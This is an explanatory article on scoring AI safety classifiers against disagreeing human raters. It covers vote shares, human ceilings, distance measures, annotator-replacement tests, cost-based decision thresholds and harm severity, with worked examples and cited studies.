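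An "unsure" answer can mean "I can't tell whether this is unsafe" or "both labels are fine". Someone who doesn't know whether a list of chemicals is dangerous may still be sure that only one label is right. An expert could settle that doubt, but not a case that the policy leaves open. Pavlovic and colleagues defend the "unsure" option because it identifies difficult items and, according to the research they cite, does not encourage carelessness. A form can keep the option and avoid the confusion by offering "I don't know" and "either label is reasonable" as separate answers.

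A tester who collects each rater's set of acceptable answers can still lose information by averaging them. Pavlovic and colleagues turned each person's answers into probabilities that add up to 1, then averaged them over all raters. Someone who said "yes" to both 4 and 9 contributed half a vote to each. If half of the raters accept only 4 and half accept only 9, the average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if everyone accepts both. The researchers reported people's uncertainty separately, which preserves some of the difference, but only publishing each person's full set preserves all of it.

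It is unclear whether acceptable sets take longer to collect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that they may be quicker for yes/no questions, because people don't have to struggle to pick one answer, and slower when there are many options. They also argue that hastily collected sets are good enough for ranking judges. Their simulations support this only when people's mistakes are unrelated to the differences between the judges. If people wrongly judge the user's question instead of the chatbot's response, and one judge makes the same mistake, the ranking will favour that judge.

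### The analogy with translation

Accepting several answers has a precedent in machine translation. A sentence can have many good translations, so a program that compares a translation with a single reference may penalise a good one for using different words. Testers can reduce this problem by collecting several human translations as references. One way to combine them is to score the translation against each and keep the highest score, which in effect compares it with the nearest reference. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) describes this method and reports that using several references brought automatic scores for individual passages closer to human judgments.

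Chatbot replies have the same problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a restaurant customer who asks for the bill. The system replied that it would grab the bill and be right back, and people rated this reply 5 on average. The only reference reply was a question about how everything had been, so a measure of shared words and word pairs gave the system 0.03. With four more references, including "i'll be right back with it", the score rose to 0.33. Across the study, agreement with human ratings rose sharply until there were three to five references and levelled off at about eight.

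More references do not always help. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) compared 22 translation systems using BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap. BLEU scores with several references matched human judgments no better than scores with one, but new, carefully prepared references did improve the match. The results may differ partly because of what the studies scored, since a reference that is unfair to one passage matters less when a tester averages over a whole system's output. For safety labels, a few careful judgments may likewise be more useful than many careless ones.

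The analogy fails for yes/no labels in a more basic way. Even with eight reference translations, almost every possible sentence is wrong, so the test can detect a bad translation. A person labeling digits who accepts both 4 and 9 still rules out the other eight. But a rater who accepts both "safe" and "unsafe" rules out nothing, so if a test counts both labels as correct, no classifier can fail the item.

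Items for which both labels count as correct raise classifiers' scores and narrow the gaps between them. Suppose a test set has 200 responses, and both labels count as correct for 60 of them. On the other 140, one classifier is right 90% of the time and another 80%. Their overall scores are 93% and 86%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to seven. A classifier that picks between the two labels at random would score about 65%. Dropping the 60 responses would rank the classifiers in the same order without inflating their scores.

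### Handling items that accept both labels

Dropping these items is the simplest option, and it is honest if the tester reports how many were dropped. It works best when raters have given sets of acceptable answers, because the tester can then remove items where individual raters accept more than one answer and keep those where raters disagree with each other. With vote shares alone, the tester can't tell the two kinds apart and drops both. Even a careful selection leaves out borderline responses that occur in real use. Test makers can make such items rarer by adding context and refining definitions, but Guerdan and colleagues note that it is often difficult to remove all doubt about properties as subjective as helpfulness.

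Another option is to add a "both" or "borderline" label and expect the classifier to use it. This makes it possible again for a classifier to get the item wrong, by calling it clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, has a similar third label, "controversial", but someone still has to decide how to treat controversial content. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts it as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. Neither mode is always better. The smallest model's F1 was 64.8 in strict mode and 73.4 in loose mode on one benchmark, but 84.3 and 73.0 on another.

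For its average scores, the report uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. This gives an average of 80.8 across three benchmarks, including these two, compared with 78.0 for strict mode alone and 76.5 for loose mode alone. A developer has to choose a mode before seeing the right answers, so the lower figures better indicate how the classifier would perform in actual use. Raters who don't want to think can also default to a third label, and having that label makes results hard to compare with those of two-label tests.

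A tester can also keep the item and score the classifier against the shares, using distance measures like those in the next section. If all raters accept "safe" for an item and 60% also accept "unsafe", the shares still favour "safe", though only slightly. Scoring against the shares keeps the most information, but it requires a classifier that produces a graded score and enough raters to estimate the shares.

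Acceptable sets show that the tester also has to decide which share counts if the classifier must block or pass the response. Guerdan and colleagues use the share of people who accept "unsafe". Under that rule, the flexible panel's response scores 1, and the classifier should block it at any threshold. A more permissive developer might count only people who reject "safe", which gives the same response a score of 0. The divided panel's response scores 0.5 under either rule.

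Finally, the tester can use the item to test escalation, the practice of sending difficult cases to a human reviewer. This requires a classifier that can escalate, and the test must also include clear items, since otherwise a classifier that escalated everything would get a perfect score. It makes sense for someone accountable to decide when a 50–50 vote means that people are divided, but a reviewer adds very little when everyone accepts both labels, because either decision would have been fine. A test that rewards escalation whenever votes split evenly would therefore encourage developers to waste reviewers' time.

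## Scoring a classifier against many human answers

To score a classifier on a test set that keeps every vote, the tester has to compare each output with many human answers. The tester can do this in several ways, which can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

### Agreement with the majority and with individual raters

Accuracy against the majority label, which Guerdan and colleagues call the hit rate, is the share of items on which the classifier picks the label that more people chose. In the invented test set from the first section, classifier A scores 100% and classifier B scores 75%.

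Expected agreement is the probability that the classifier's label matches the vote of a rater drawn at random. If p is the vote share for "unsafe", the label "unsafe" earns p and the label "safe" earns 1 − p. The vote shares in the invented set are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the scores are:

A: (1 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 1) / 4 = 0.825

B: (1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 1) / 4 = 0.725

The gap shrinks from 25 points to ten because B disagreed with the majority only on response 3, where three of the ten raters agreed with B. Going against the majority on an item lowers a classifier's score on that item by |2p − 1|, the margin of the vote, which is 0.4 for response 3 and 1 for a unanimous item.

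### The human ceiling

No yes/no classifier can beat A's 0.825 on these four responses. Each item earns either p or 1 − p, so the best possible score is the average of the larger of the two:

ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p) = (1 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 1) / 4 = 0.825

A classifier reaches the ceiling by always choosing the majority label. Choosing at random between the two labels doesn't help, since an average of p and 1 − p can't exceed the larger of the two.

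The same raw score can therefore mean different things. Suppose the raters of one test set are unanimous on half of the items and split 6–4 on the rest. The ceiling is 0.80, so a classifier that scores 80% has matched the majority on every item. In a second test set, the raters are unanimous on 95% of the items and split 9–1 on the others, so the ceiling is 0.995. A classifier that scores 80% there has differed from the majority on about a fifth of the items, most of them unanimous. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) criticize accuracy and F1 for the same reason in *AltRA-Test*. Individual people also disagree with the majority label, so we can't tell whether a score is good without knowing how well people do on the task.

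The typical human score is a separate figure from the ceiling. All ten raters agree on responses 1 and 4, but only 21 of the 45 pairs of raters agree on response 2 and 24 of 45 on response 3. Average agreement across the four responses is 0.75, which is what a typical rater scores against the others. A scores above that figure and B scores just below it. Matching a typical rater is easier than reaching the ceiling, because a person sometimes holds a minority view or makes a mistake, while a classifier can side with the majority every time.

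The ceiling is also less reliable when panels are small. If people are evenly divided over an item, its true ceiling is 0.5. But three raters can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the ceiling calculated from their votes will average 0.75.

### Distance from the vote share

Many classifiers produce a probability, which a tester can compare directly with the vote share. Suppose that A's labels came from the probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, and B's from 0.95, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.05, both with a decision threshold of 0.5. A is nearly certain about everything, while B is unsure about the two responses that divided the raters. If q is the predicted probability of "unsafe", the usual measures for one item are:

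absolute error = |q − p|

squared error = (q − p)²

cross-entropy = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

KL divergence = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table shows the averages over the four responses. For the last four rows, lower is better.

| Score | Classifier A | Classifier B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Expected agreement | 0.825 | 0.725 | 0.825 |
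| Absolute error | 0.170 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| KL divergence | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0 |

B now does better on all four distance measures. It put response 3 on the wrong side of the threshold, but its probabilities were closer to the raters' votes overall.

Absolute error is the easiest to read, since B's forecasts are off by ten percentage points on average. It works only against the vote share, however, and not against single votes. If six of ten raters vote "unsafe", a forecast of 0.6 is on average 0.48 away from a single vote, and a forecast of 1 is only 0.40 away. A tester who averages absolute errors over individual votes will reward overconfidence. (The errors in *PLURIHARMS* were averages over individual ratings, so the best single prediction there was the median rating and not the mean.)

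Squared error is lowest on average when the classifier forecasts the vote share, even if it is scored against single votes. If a share p of people vote yes, scoring against single votes instead of the vote share adds an average of p(1 − p) to the squared error, and this amount is the same for every classifier. One large error also raises the score more than several small errors with the same total.

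Cross-entropy is a common choice for training classifiers. It includes the raters' own disagreement, so even a perfect forecast scores above zero when raters disagree. If one rater in ten votes "unsafe", the disagreement adds 0.325 to the score. KL divergence subtracts that part, and the two measures always rank classifiers in the same order. Both heavily penalize misplaced certainty. In the same example, lowering a forecast from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the KL divergence from 0.14 to 0.37, although the absolute error barely changes and the one "unsafe" vote may have been a mistake. If a tester treats a classifier's yes/no labels as probabilities of 0 and 1, both scores are infinite for any item with a split vote.

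### The Learning with Disagreements shared task

Such problems led the organisers of a series of research competitions to change their scoring. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, in which teams built systems to predict how people had labelled texts. The organisers replaced cross-entropy, which earlier editions had used, with two distance measures, citing research that found cross-entropy had several counterintuitive properties.

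For unordered labels, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all labels. With two labels, this is twice the absolute error. For rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the answers are. Suppose every rater gives a response 4 out of 5 for harm. A forecast that everyone will say 5 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and a forecast that everyone will say 1 has a distance of 3. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases. The choice of distance would matter for a guard model with ordered labels such as "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", because confusing "safe" with "unsafe" is a worse error than confusing either with "controversial".

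A second task asked teams to predict each rater's answer. For yes/no labels, the score was the share of raters whose answer the system got wrong. A classifier that predicts the same answer for every rater has an error rate of 1 minus its expected agreement, so A's would be 0.175. A system that has learned how individual raters tend to answer can do better, because the ceiling applies only to classifiers that predict one answer for everyone. Two teams combined the tasks by predicting the individual answers and deriving the distribution of votes from them.

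Fifteen teams submitted predictions for the 2025 task. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, so its results provide little evidence about safety labels. The 2023 edition was more relevant, with datasets on hate speech, misogyny and offensive language.

### Separate scores for unanimous and contested items

A classifier's average score over a whole test set depends on the mix of easy and hard items, so a test maker can raise every classifier's score by adding easy ones. Reporting scores separately for unanimous and contested responses avoids this. Classifier B matches the majority on both of the unanimous responses but only one of the two contested ones. The automated refusal panel described earlier also made all its errors on responses that divided the human raters.

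Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, cite a study with 100 ratings per item, in which models were almost perfect on items with high agreement and no better than chance on items with low agreement. The second result is less bad than it sounds, because when people split 55–45, even a perfect classifier has an expected agreement of only 0.55. Each group of items therefore needs its own ceiling. On the two contested responses in the invented set, the ceiling is 0.65. Classifier A scores 0.65 and classifier B scores 0.45, which is worse than chance.

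Developers also need to respond to the two scores differently, because errors on unanimous items are usually plain defects, while errors on contested items may mean that the classifier follows a different definition from most of the raters, as WildGuard seems to have done with refusals. A small panel can make contested items look unanimous, though. If 70% of people would call a response safe, three raters will still be unanimous 37% of the time.

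### Toxicity scores after a correction for disagreement

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration of how much majority labels can overstate a classifier's performance. The researchers estimated how consistently each rater answered and used this to separate stable opinions from noise. They then compared each prediction with every rater's stable opinion instead of one gold label.

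For a task on toxic comments, the ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gordon told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that seemingly near-perfect scores lead some people to think they can use such models as a black box.

The classifier had not changed, and its errors do not account for all of the fall. When people firmly disagree about a comment, some of them will object to any output. The 0.73 score is a better measure of how often users would be dissatisfied than of how much a developer could improve the model. Measuring the room for improvement would also require the best score that any single set of outputs could reach.

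A simplified calculation shows why the noise has to come out first. If every rater gives the wrong label by accident with probability e, the share of raters who really hold the view "unsafe" is:

corrected share = (p − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e at 15%, the rate estimated earlier from raters who changed their answers, the share for response 2 rises from 0.6 to 0.64 and the share for response 3 falls from 0.3 to 0.21. If responses 1 and 4 stay unanimous, A's expected agreement rises to 0.857 and B's falls to 0.714. Without the correction, A would lose points for disagreeing with raters' slips. But the formula gives response 1 a share of 1.21, which is impossible. Raters probably slip less often on clear items, so using a single rate for all items corrects the clear ones too much.

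### GPT-4 and the DICES raters

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, asked five language models to rate how unsafe the chatbot's responses were in the 350 DICES conversations. They then calculated the correlation between each model's ratings and the fraction of 112 raters who had called each conversation unsafe. To make the comparison fair, they also turned the models' five-point ratings into yes/no labels.

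GPT-4, the best of the five models, reached a correlation of 0.59, while the median rater reached 0.51. GPT-4 beat about four fifths of the individual raters, but the average of three randomly chosen people reached 0.72. Averaging cancels out some of the mistakes and personal quirks, so beating one person is much easier than replacing a small panel. The models are old now, but comparing a model with the average of three people is still a useful test.

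GPT-4 and the raters also disagreed in two regular ways that the correlation doesn't show. GPT-4 labeled 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous reply. GPT-4 labeled another 21 conversations unsafe that most raters called safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased remark, such as a positive stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful one. These look like differences in standards, which a developer might be able to reduce by rewriting the prompt. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the disagreements, because when the researchers split the 112 raters randomly into halves, the two halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95.

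### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with individual people into a formal test of whether a language model can replace human raters. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate how many of the remaining raters chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the person left out.
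2. Count the share of items on which the model matches the remaining raters at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because a model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced share. If so, the model beats this rater.
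5. Repeat the procedure for every rater, with a correction for running many tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Response 2 illustrates the first two steps. If we leave out one of the four raters who voted "safe", six of the remaining nine voted "unsafe". Classifier A matches those six and the omitted rater matches the other three, so A does better. If we leave out a rater who voted "unsafe", A and that rater each match five of the remaining nine, so they tie.

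The test has a serious weakness for guard models, because most ordinary traffic is safe. Suppose crowd workers label 200 responses, unanimously calling 190 safe and ten unsafe. A guard model that never flags anything ties with every rater on the 190 and loses on the ten. Its share is 0.95 and each rater's is 1, a gap smaller than the allowance of 0.1. With 200 items the result is statistically significant, so the model counts as beating every rater and passes the test, even though it missed all ten unsafe responses. Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of summaries where 89% of the majority scores were 5 out of 5. They fix it by weighting the items so that each majority label counts equally. The guard model then matches the raters on only half of the total weight and fails.

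The test also favors models that follow the majority more than its design suggests. Calderon and colleagues wanted to value every rater's perspective. But they prove that a model that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect result when the comparison is based on matching labels. A rater who voted with the majority can only tie with this model, and one who voted against it matches fewer of the other raters than the model does. For subjective tasks such as hate speech, they suggest giving more weight to sensitive raters or to items that a single person flags. Someone then has to choose the weights, the same decision that the designer of a jury faces.

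### Newer models on the same conversations

Omar and colleagues, who include Calderon, developed a second test that does not need the same people to label every item. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the two panels. By default, the replacement may increase the raters' disagreement by a tenth:

allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

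The test repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if its panel stays within the limit in at least 95% of them. The guard model that never flags anything would fail because the human panel's alpha is 1, so the allowed loss is zero.

On the DICES conversations, the human raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20, so a panel containing the model had to stay above about 0.12. Four of 11 models passed when each used its best prompting method: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 3 12B. Nine passed the older alternative annotator test, and only two passed a third test of whether a model is indistinguishable from a human rater. The older test barely separated GPT-5.6 Terra, which beat 88% of the raters, from the tiny Llama 3.2 3B, which beat 87%. An uneven distribution of labels may be part of the reason, since a plain count of matching labels,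 unlike alpha, doesn't correct for chance agreement.

Omar and colleagues point out that DICES has no gold labels to show which test is right. They did have gold labels for a set of photographs, where their test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. That is reassuring, but recognising a ship in a photograph is a different kind of task from judging a conversation.

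The results varied greatly between tasks. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 47% of cases when each used its best prompting method. With the default prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, no model passed on a dataset about the severity of hate speech.

A model can also match the whole panel but not every group within it. When the researchers ran the DICES test separately for 13 groups of raters by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three models failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in two more groups. All these failures were by small margins, and testing more groups gives a model more chances to fail. The test also allowed the smallest loss for Latinx raters, because they agreed with one another more than any other group did. Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 matched raters of different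 races and genders, but considered the dataset too small to rule one out.

All of these were general language models. There is less evidence on guard models, and it comes mainly from *PLURIHARMS* and the refusal panel. In *PLURIHARMS*, WildGuard predicted individual ratings poorly. The refusal panel agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

### Errors that people and classifiers share

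A classifier can reach the human ceiling by making the same mistakes as the raters. If most of a panel misses an insult to a small group, a guard model that also misses it gets the highest possible score. The "scrawny" conversation may be an example, since most of the crowd called it safe and the experts did not. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the raters.

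Errors that people share also count against a classifier that avoids them. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, models that made fewer errors than people passed every time when the people and the model tended to choose the same wrong labels. The pass rate for these better models fell to 91% when only the people tended to choose those labels, because the models' correct answers then disagreed with the people's errors.

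A language model may have seen a public dataset's human labels during training, which Calderon and colleagues list as a limitation of their own experiments. DICES has been public since 2023, so a high score on it could partly reflect memorized labels.

The ceiling is still useful, because a tester can see when a classifier has nothing more to gain from agreeing with this panel. But more votes from similar people won't show whether the panel was right. To find out, a tester can add items whose correct label is known independently, such as instructions that a chemist has confirmed would produce a poison, or ask experts to check a sample of the unanimous items. Reading the disagreements, as Movva and colleagues did, helps to find errors that only the classifier or only the panel makes, but not errors they share.

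### Matching opinion and deciding well

Kang and Mussmann object to vote-share scores for a different reason. They argue that these scores measure whether a classifier's probabilities match the spread of human opinion, not whether its decisions are good. Suppose 55% of raters call a response unsafe. Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.65 are equally far from the vote share, but with a threshold of 0.5 only the second leads to a block. In an extreme case, a classifier that picked a random rater's vote on each run would reproduce the vote shares perfectly over many runs. But it would block response 2 six times out of ten and pass it the other four, which users would not consider a sensible policy. Kang and Mussmann propose a score, explained in the next section, that weights each wrong decision by how lopsided the vote was.

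The objection is right about classifiers that have to act, but it also applies to expected agreement. That score is based on the assumption that the majority should decide, so it always ranks A above B. Suppose a developer wants to block anything that at least a quarter of raters consider unsafe. Response 3 has a vote share of 0.3, so it should be blocked. If the developer lowers both classifiers' thresholds to 0.25, B makes the right decision on all four responses, but A still passes response 3 because it gave that response a probability of only 0.02.

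A forecast close to the vote share lets a developer choose the threshold later, or use different thresholds for different products, whereas a yes/no label fixes the threshold in advance. Scores based on distance from the vote share are therefore a good way to compare classifiers before the developer has chosen a threshold. After that, the test should score the classifier's decisions at the chosen threshold.

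## When a miss and a false alarm cost different amounts

A guard model that passes a response telling a user to mix two dangerous cleaning products could put someone in hospital, while one that blocks harmless advice on removing a stain wastes some of the user's time. A developer who considers misses worse than false alarms should flag some responses that are probably harmless. How much worse a miss is determines how likely harm must be before a response is flagged.

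### From two costs to a decision threshold

Let p be the probability that a response is harmful. If the guard model flags the response, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If it passes the response, it makes a miss with probability p. Flagging is at least as good as passing when its expected cost is no higher:

(1 − p) × C(false alarm) ≤ p × C(miss)

Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

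p ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, point out that only the relative costs matter, so doubling both does not change the threshold. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

The next table applies these costs to the invented test set from the first section. It uses the share of "unsafe" votes as the probability of harm, an assumption examined below.

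| AI response | Vote share | Cost of flagging | Cost of passing | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | flags: 0 | flags: 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | flags: 0.4 | flags: 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | passes: 1.2 | flags: 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | passes: 0 | passes: 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.6 | 1.1 |

B makes the decision with the lower expected loss every time, so no classifier could do better on these responses. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked A, because it matched the majority label on all four, even though its expected loss is almost 50% higher than B's.

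The classifiers differ only on response 3, where B does better if a miss counts more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as a false alarm. B's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the ratio being exactly four. A tester who can't defend one exact ratio can report this break-even point and let readers compare it with the ratio they think is right.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general rule that also allows correct decisions to have costs, and warned against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known dataset of loan applications has this problem. It sets the cost of refusing a bad customer at 0 and of refusing a good one at 1, for the lost profit, even though a refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way. A tester could make a similar mistake by counting a useful answer as a benefit when the guard model passes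 it and the loss of that answer as a cost when the guard model blocks it.

The threshold also works only if the classifier's probabilities are roughly right, and A's 0.02 for response 3 is far too low. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), a study of ways to build costs into classifiers, describes an alternative, which is to try many thresholds on a separate set of labelled items and keep the one with the lowest cost. A threshold of 0.02 would bring A's cost down to 1.1 as well, because A ranks the four responses correctly. But a threshold chosen from only four responses could easily fail on new ones.

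Some developers may prefer not to assign a number to how bad a miss is. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the false omission rate, the share of passed items that turn out to be harmful, which a developer can cap. With vote shares as probabilities, A's rate is (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 15% and B's is zero, so only B would meet a cap of 5%. However, a cap is hard to interpret unless the developer knows how common harmful responses are. If 1% of all responses are harmful, a program that passes everything has a rate of 1% and also meets the 5% cap.

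### Is a vote share a probability of harm?

The calculation above multiplied the cost of a miss by the vote share, as if three "unsafe" votes out of ten meant a 30% chance of harm. That can be a reasonable guess when the votes are evidence about a fact, as when chemists judge whether a mixture gives off a toxic gas. But if three of ten raters find a joke about a religion degrading, the 30% is the share of raters who object to it, not the chance that it will injure anyone.

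Even on questions of fact, a panel without the relevant knowledge may unanimously call a dangerous recipe safe, and the formula would then assign no penalty to a classifier that passes it.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses the vote share as a probability and calls this a modelling choice. Yadav notes that an even split can reflect a conflict of values instead of a 50% chance that the decision is objectively wrong. The resulting figures are therefore expected costs according to a particular population of raters.

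The calculation can still hold despite this objection if the vote share is read as a count of people. If the guard model passes response 3, it overrules three raters at a cost of 4 each, or 12 in total. If it flags the response, it overrules seven raters at a cost of 1 each, or 7 in total. Flagging still has the lower total, but the 4 now means that overruling one person who considers the response unsafe is as bad as overruling four who consider it safe. A developer might defend that ratio for threats but reject it for political satire. This reading also requires a panel that represents the people whose judgments should count.

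A low threshold gives some minorities more influence, but a group that makes up a tenth of the panel can't reach a threshold of 0.2 on its own, even if its members all agree. Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to raters' labels and found that most demographic groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe and the majority called safe. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. This would protect small groups better than a lower threshold, but added rules can only make the combined policy stricter, so other users would probably face more false alarms.

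### Severity as a separate question

If every miss has the same weight, missing an insult counts as much as missing instructions for making a poison. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. The bank can therefore reasonably refuse a very large payment even if it is probably legitimate. When the weight of a miss varies between items in this way, each item needs its own threshold.

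Suppose that response 3, with its vote share of 0.3, contains a mildly rude remark, and that missing it would be only as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 0.5, so the guard model should pass the response. If the response instead contains medical advice that could cause serious injury, a miss might be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.05, so the guard model should flag the response. The votes are the same in both cases, so testers need to collect severity ratings separately.

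A single harm scale can't supply both numbers. An average of 30 on the 100-point scale in *PLURIHARMS* could mean that everyone expected a small harm or that a minority expected a serious one. The published individual ratings show which of these happened, but not whether a rater who chose 30 had in mind a small harm or an unlikely large one. Li and colleagues found that people gave higher scores to prompts involving direct dangers, such as self-harm or harm to children, than to those involving psychological or social harm.

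On a better form, raters first judge whether the response is harmful, and then rate how serious the harm would be if it were. The severity question is conditional because a rater who doubts that a response is harmful might otherwise lower the severity score too, and the tester would count the same doubt twice.

Some evaluations of language models already report severity separately. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI asked human reviewers to rate responses from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and also analysed how severe the unsafe responses were. A new training method shifted responses from more severe categories to less severe ones, which a count of unsafe responses would only partly show. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) scored the severity of errors by 21 language models on 10,000 questions. Models with similar error rates made errors of quite different severity, and the error rate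 left about 65% of the variation in a severity index unexplained. Two guard models with the same number of misses could also differ in how severe those misses are.

Raters disagree about severity too. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four raters reached an alpha of 0.63 on whether prompts were harmful, but only 0.43 to 0.56 on measures of severity. Individual raters' median harm scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Such ratings are therefore more reliable for sorting harms into broad classes than for setting exact costs. Even if raters agreed, a 4 on a rating scale wouldn't mean twice the damage of a 2, so someone still has to assign a cost to each class.

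The question must also specify whose harm raters should consider. In Wang and colleagues' study of AI-generated images, 79% of raters gave a higher average score for harm to others than for harm to themselves.

### Errors that fall on different people

The total harm from a classifier's errors may not show who is harmed. If a chatbot insults a minority and the guard model misses the insult, the harm falls on members of that minority. If the guard model blocks a harmless answer, the harm falls on the user who asked. Lowering the threshold may reduce the total while moving harm from one group to another.

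Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A classifier that follows the average view therefore has more misses when judged by these groups' standards.

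People harmed by misses can also be harmed by false alarms. A gay teenager might want a guard model to block slurs and also want an answer to a question about sexual health. A stricter threshold would block more slurs but might also block the answer. Testers can make this tradeoff visible by reporting the harm from misses and false alarms separately for each affected group, but they can't use the formula to decide whether one group's gain justifies another's loss.

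### Any rater, a majority or 60%

Test makers who set a label by counting votes are also choosing a ratio of costs, often without stating it. A rule that labels an item unsafe at a vote share of t is the best rule when:

C(miss) / C(false alarm) = (1 − t) / t

This again treats the vote share as the probability of harm. The table gives the number of "unsafe" votes that different rules require.

| Rule | 3 raters | 7 raters | 10 raters | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm |
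|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater | 1 | 1 | 1 | at least 2, 6 or 9, depending on the panel |
| Share of at least 20% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| More than half | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Share of at least 60% | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2/3 |

The any-rater rule becomes stricter as the panel grows, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who objects or someone who votes by mistake. The rule makes sense for sending items to a second check, where a mistaken vote does little harm. If it were used to set gold labels, it would put many wrong labels in the test set, because raters often make mistakes.

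An "any" rule can also work in the opposite direction. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a way to restore safe behaviour in language models after further training, compared rules for combining the votes of three LLM judges. One rule counted a response as a success if any judge gave it the desired label. On the smaller models, this rule made the method look better than a majority vote did, so the researchers used the majority vote for their main results.

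*Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for guard models, uses at least three ratings per item and labels each conversation by majority. Three raters leave few alternatives to a majority rule. A 20% threshold is the same as the any-rater rule, since one vote is 33%, and a 60% threshold is the same as a majority.

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) used the 60% rule for a set of Polish safety classifiers. More than 1,500 volunteers judged 6,885 texts in five categories, such as hate and self-harm, averaging seven or eight ratings per text. The researchers trained the classifiers to predict the vote share, so a text that 66% of raters called hateful was treated differently from one that all of them called hateful. For testing, they counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of its raters had put it there.

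The classifiers flagged a text when the predicted share of raters choosing a category reached 0.5. This threshold conflicts with the test's threshold when four out of seven raters choose the category. A classifier that correctly predicts this share, 57%, flags the text, but the test counts the flag as a false alarm.

Wróbel and colleagues do not derive the 60% from the relative harm of misses and false alarms, but they say they prefer few false alarms. They argue that frequent false alarms erode trust and may lead users to switch off safety features, which would cause more misses later. This is a good reason to consider more than the immediate annoyance when estimating the harm of a false alarm.

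Their results show what the preference cost. The first version of the smaller classifier overreacted to texts about crime, so the researchers corrected the threshold for that category without changing the training. They ran both versions on 3,000 real user prompts, and people checked the flagged ones. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version | Flagged | Correct flags | False alarms |
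|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 110 | 74 | 36 |
| After the change | 85 | 66 | 19 |

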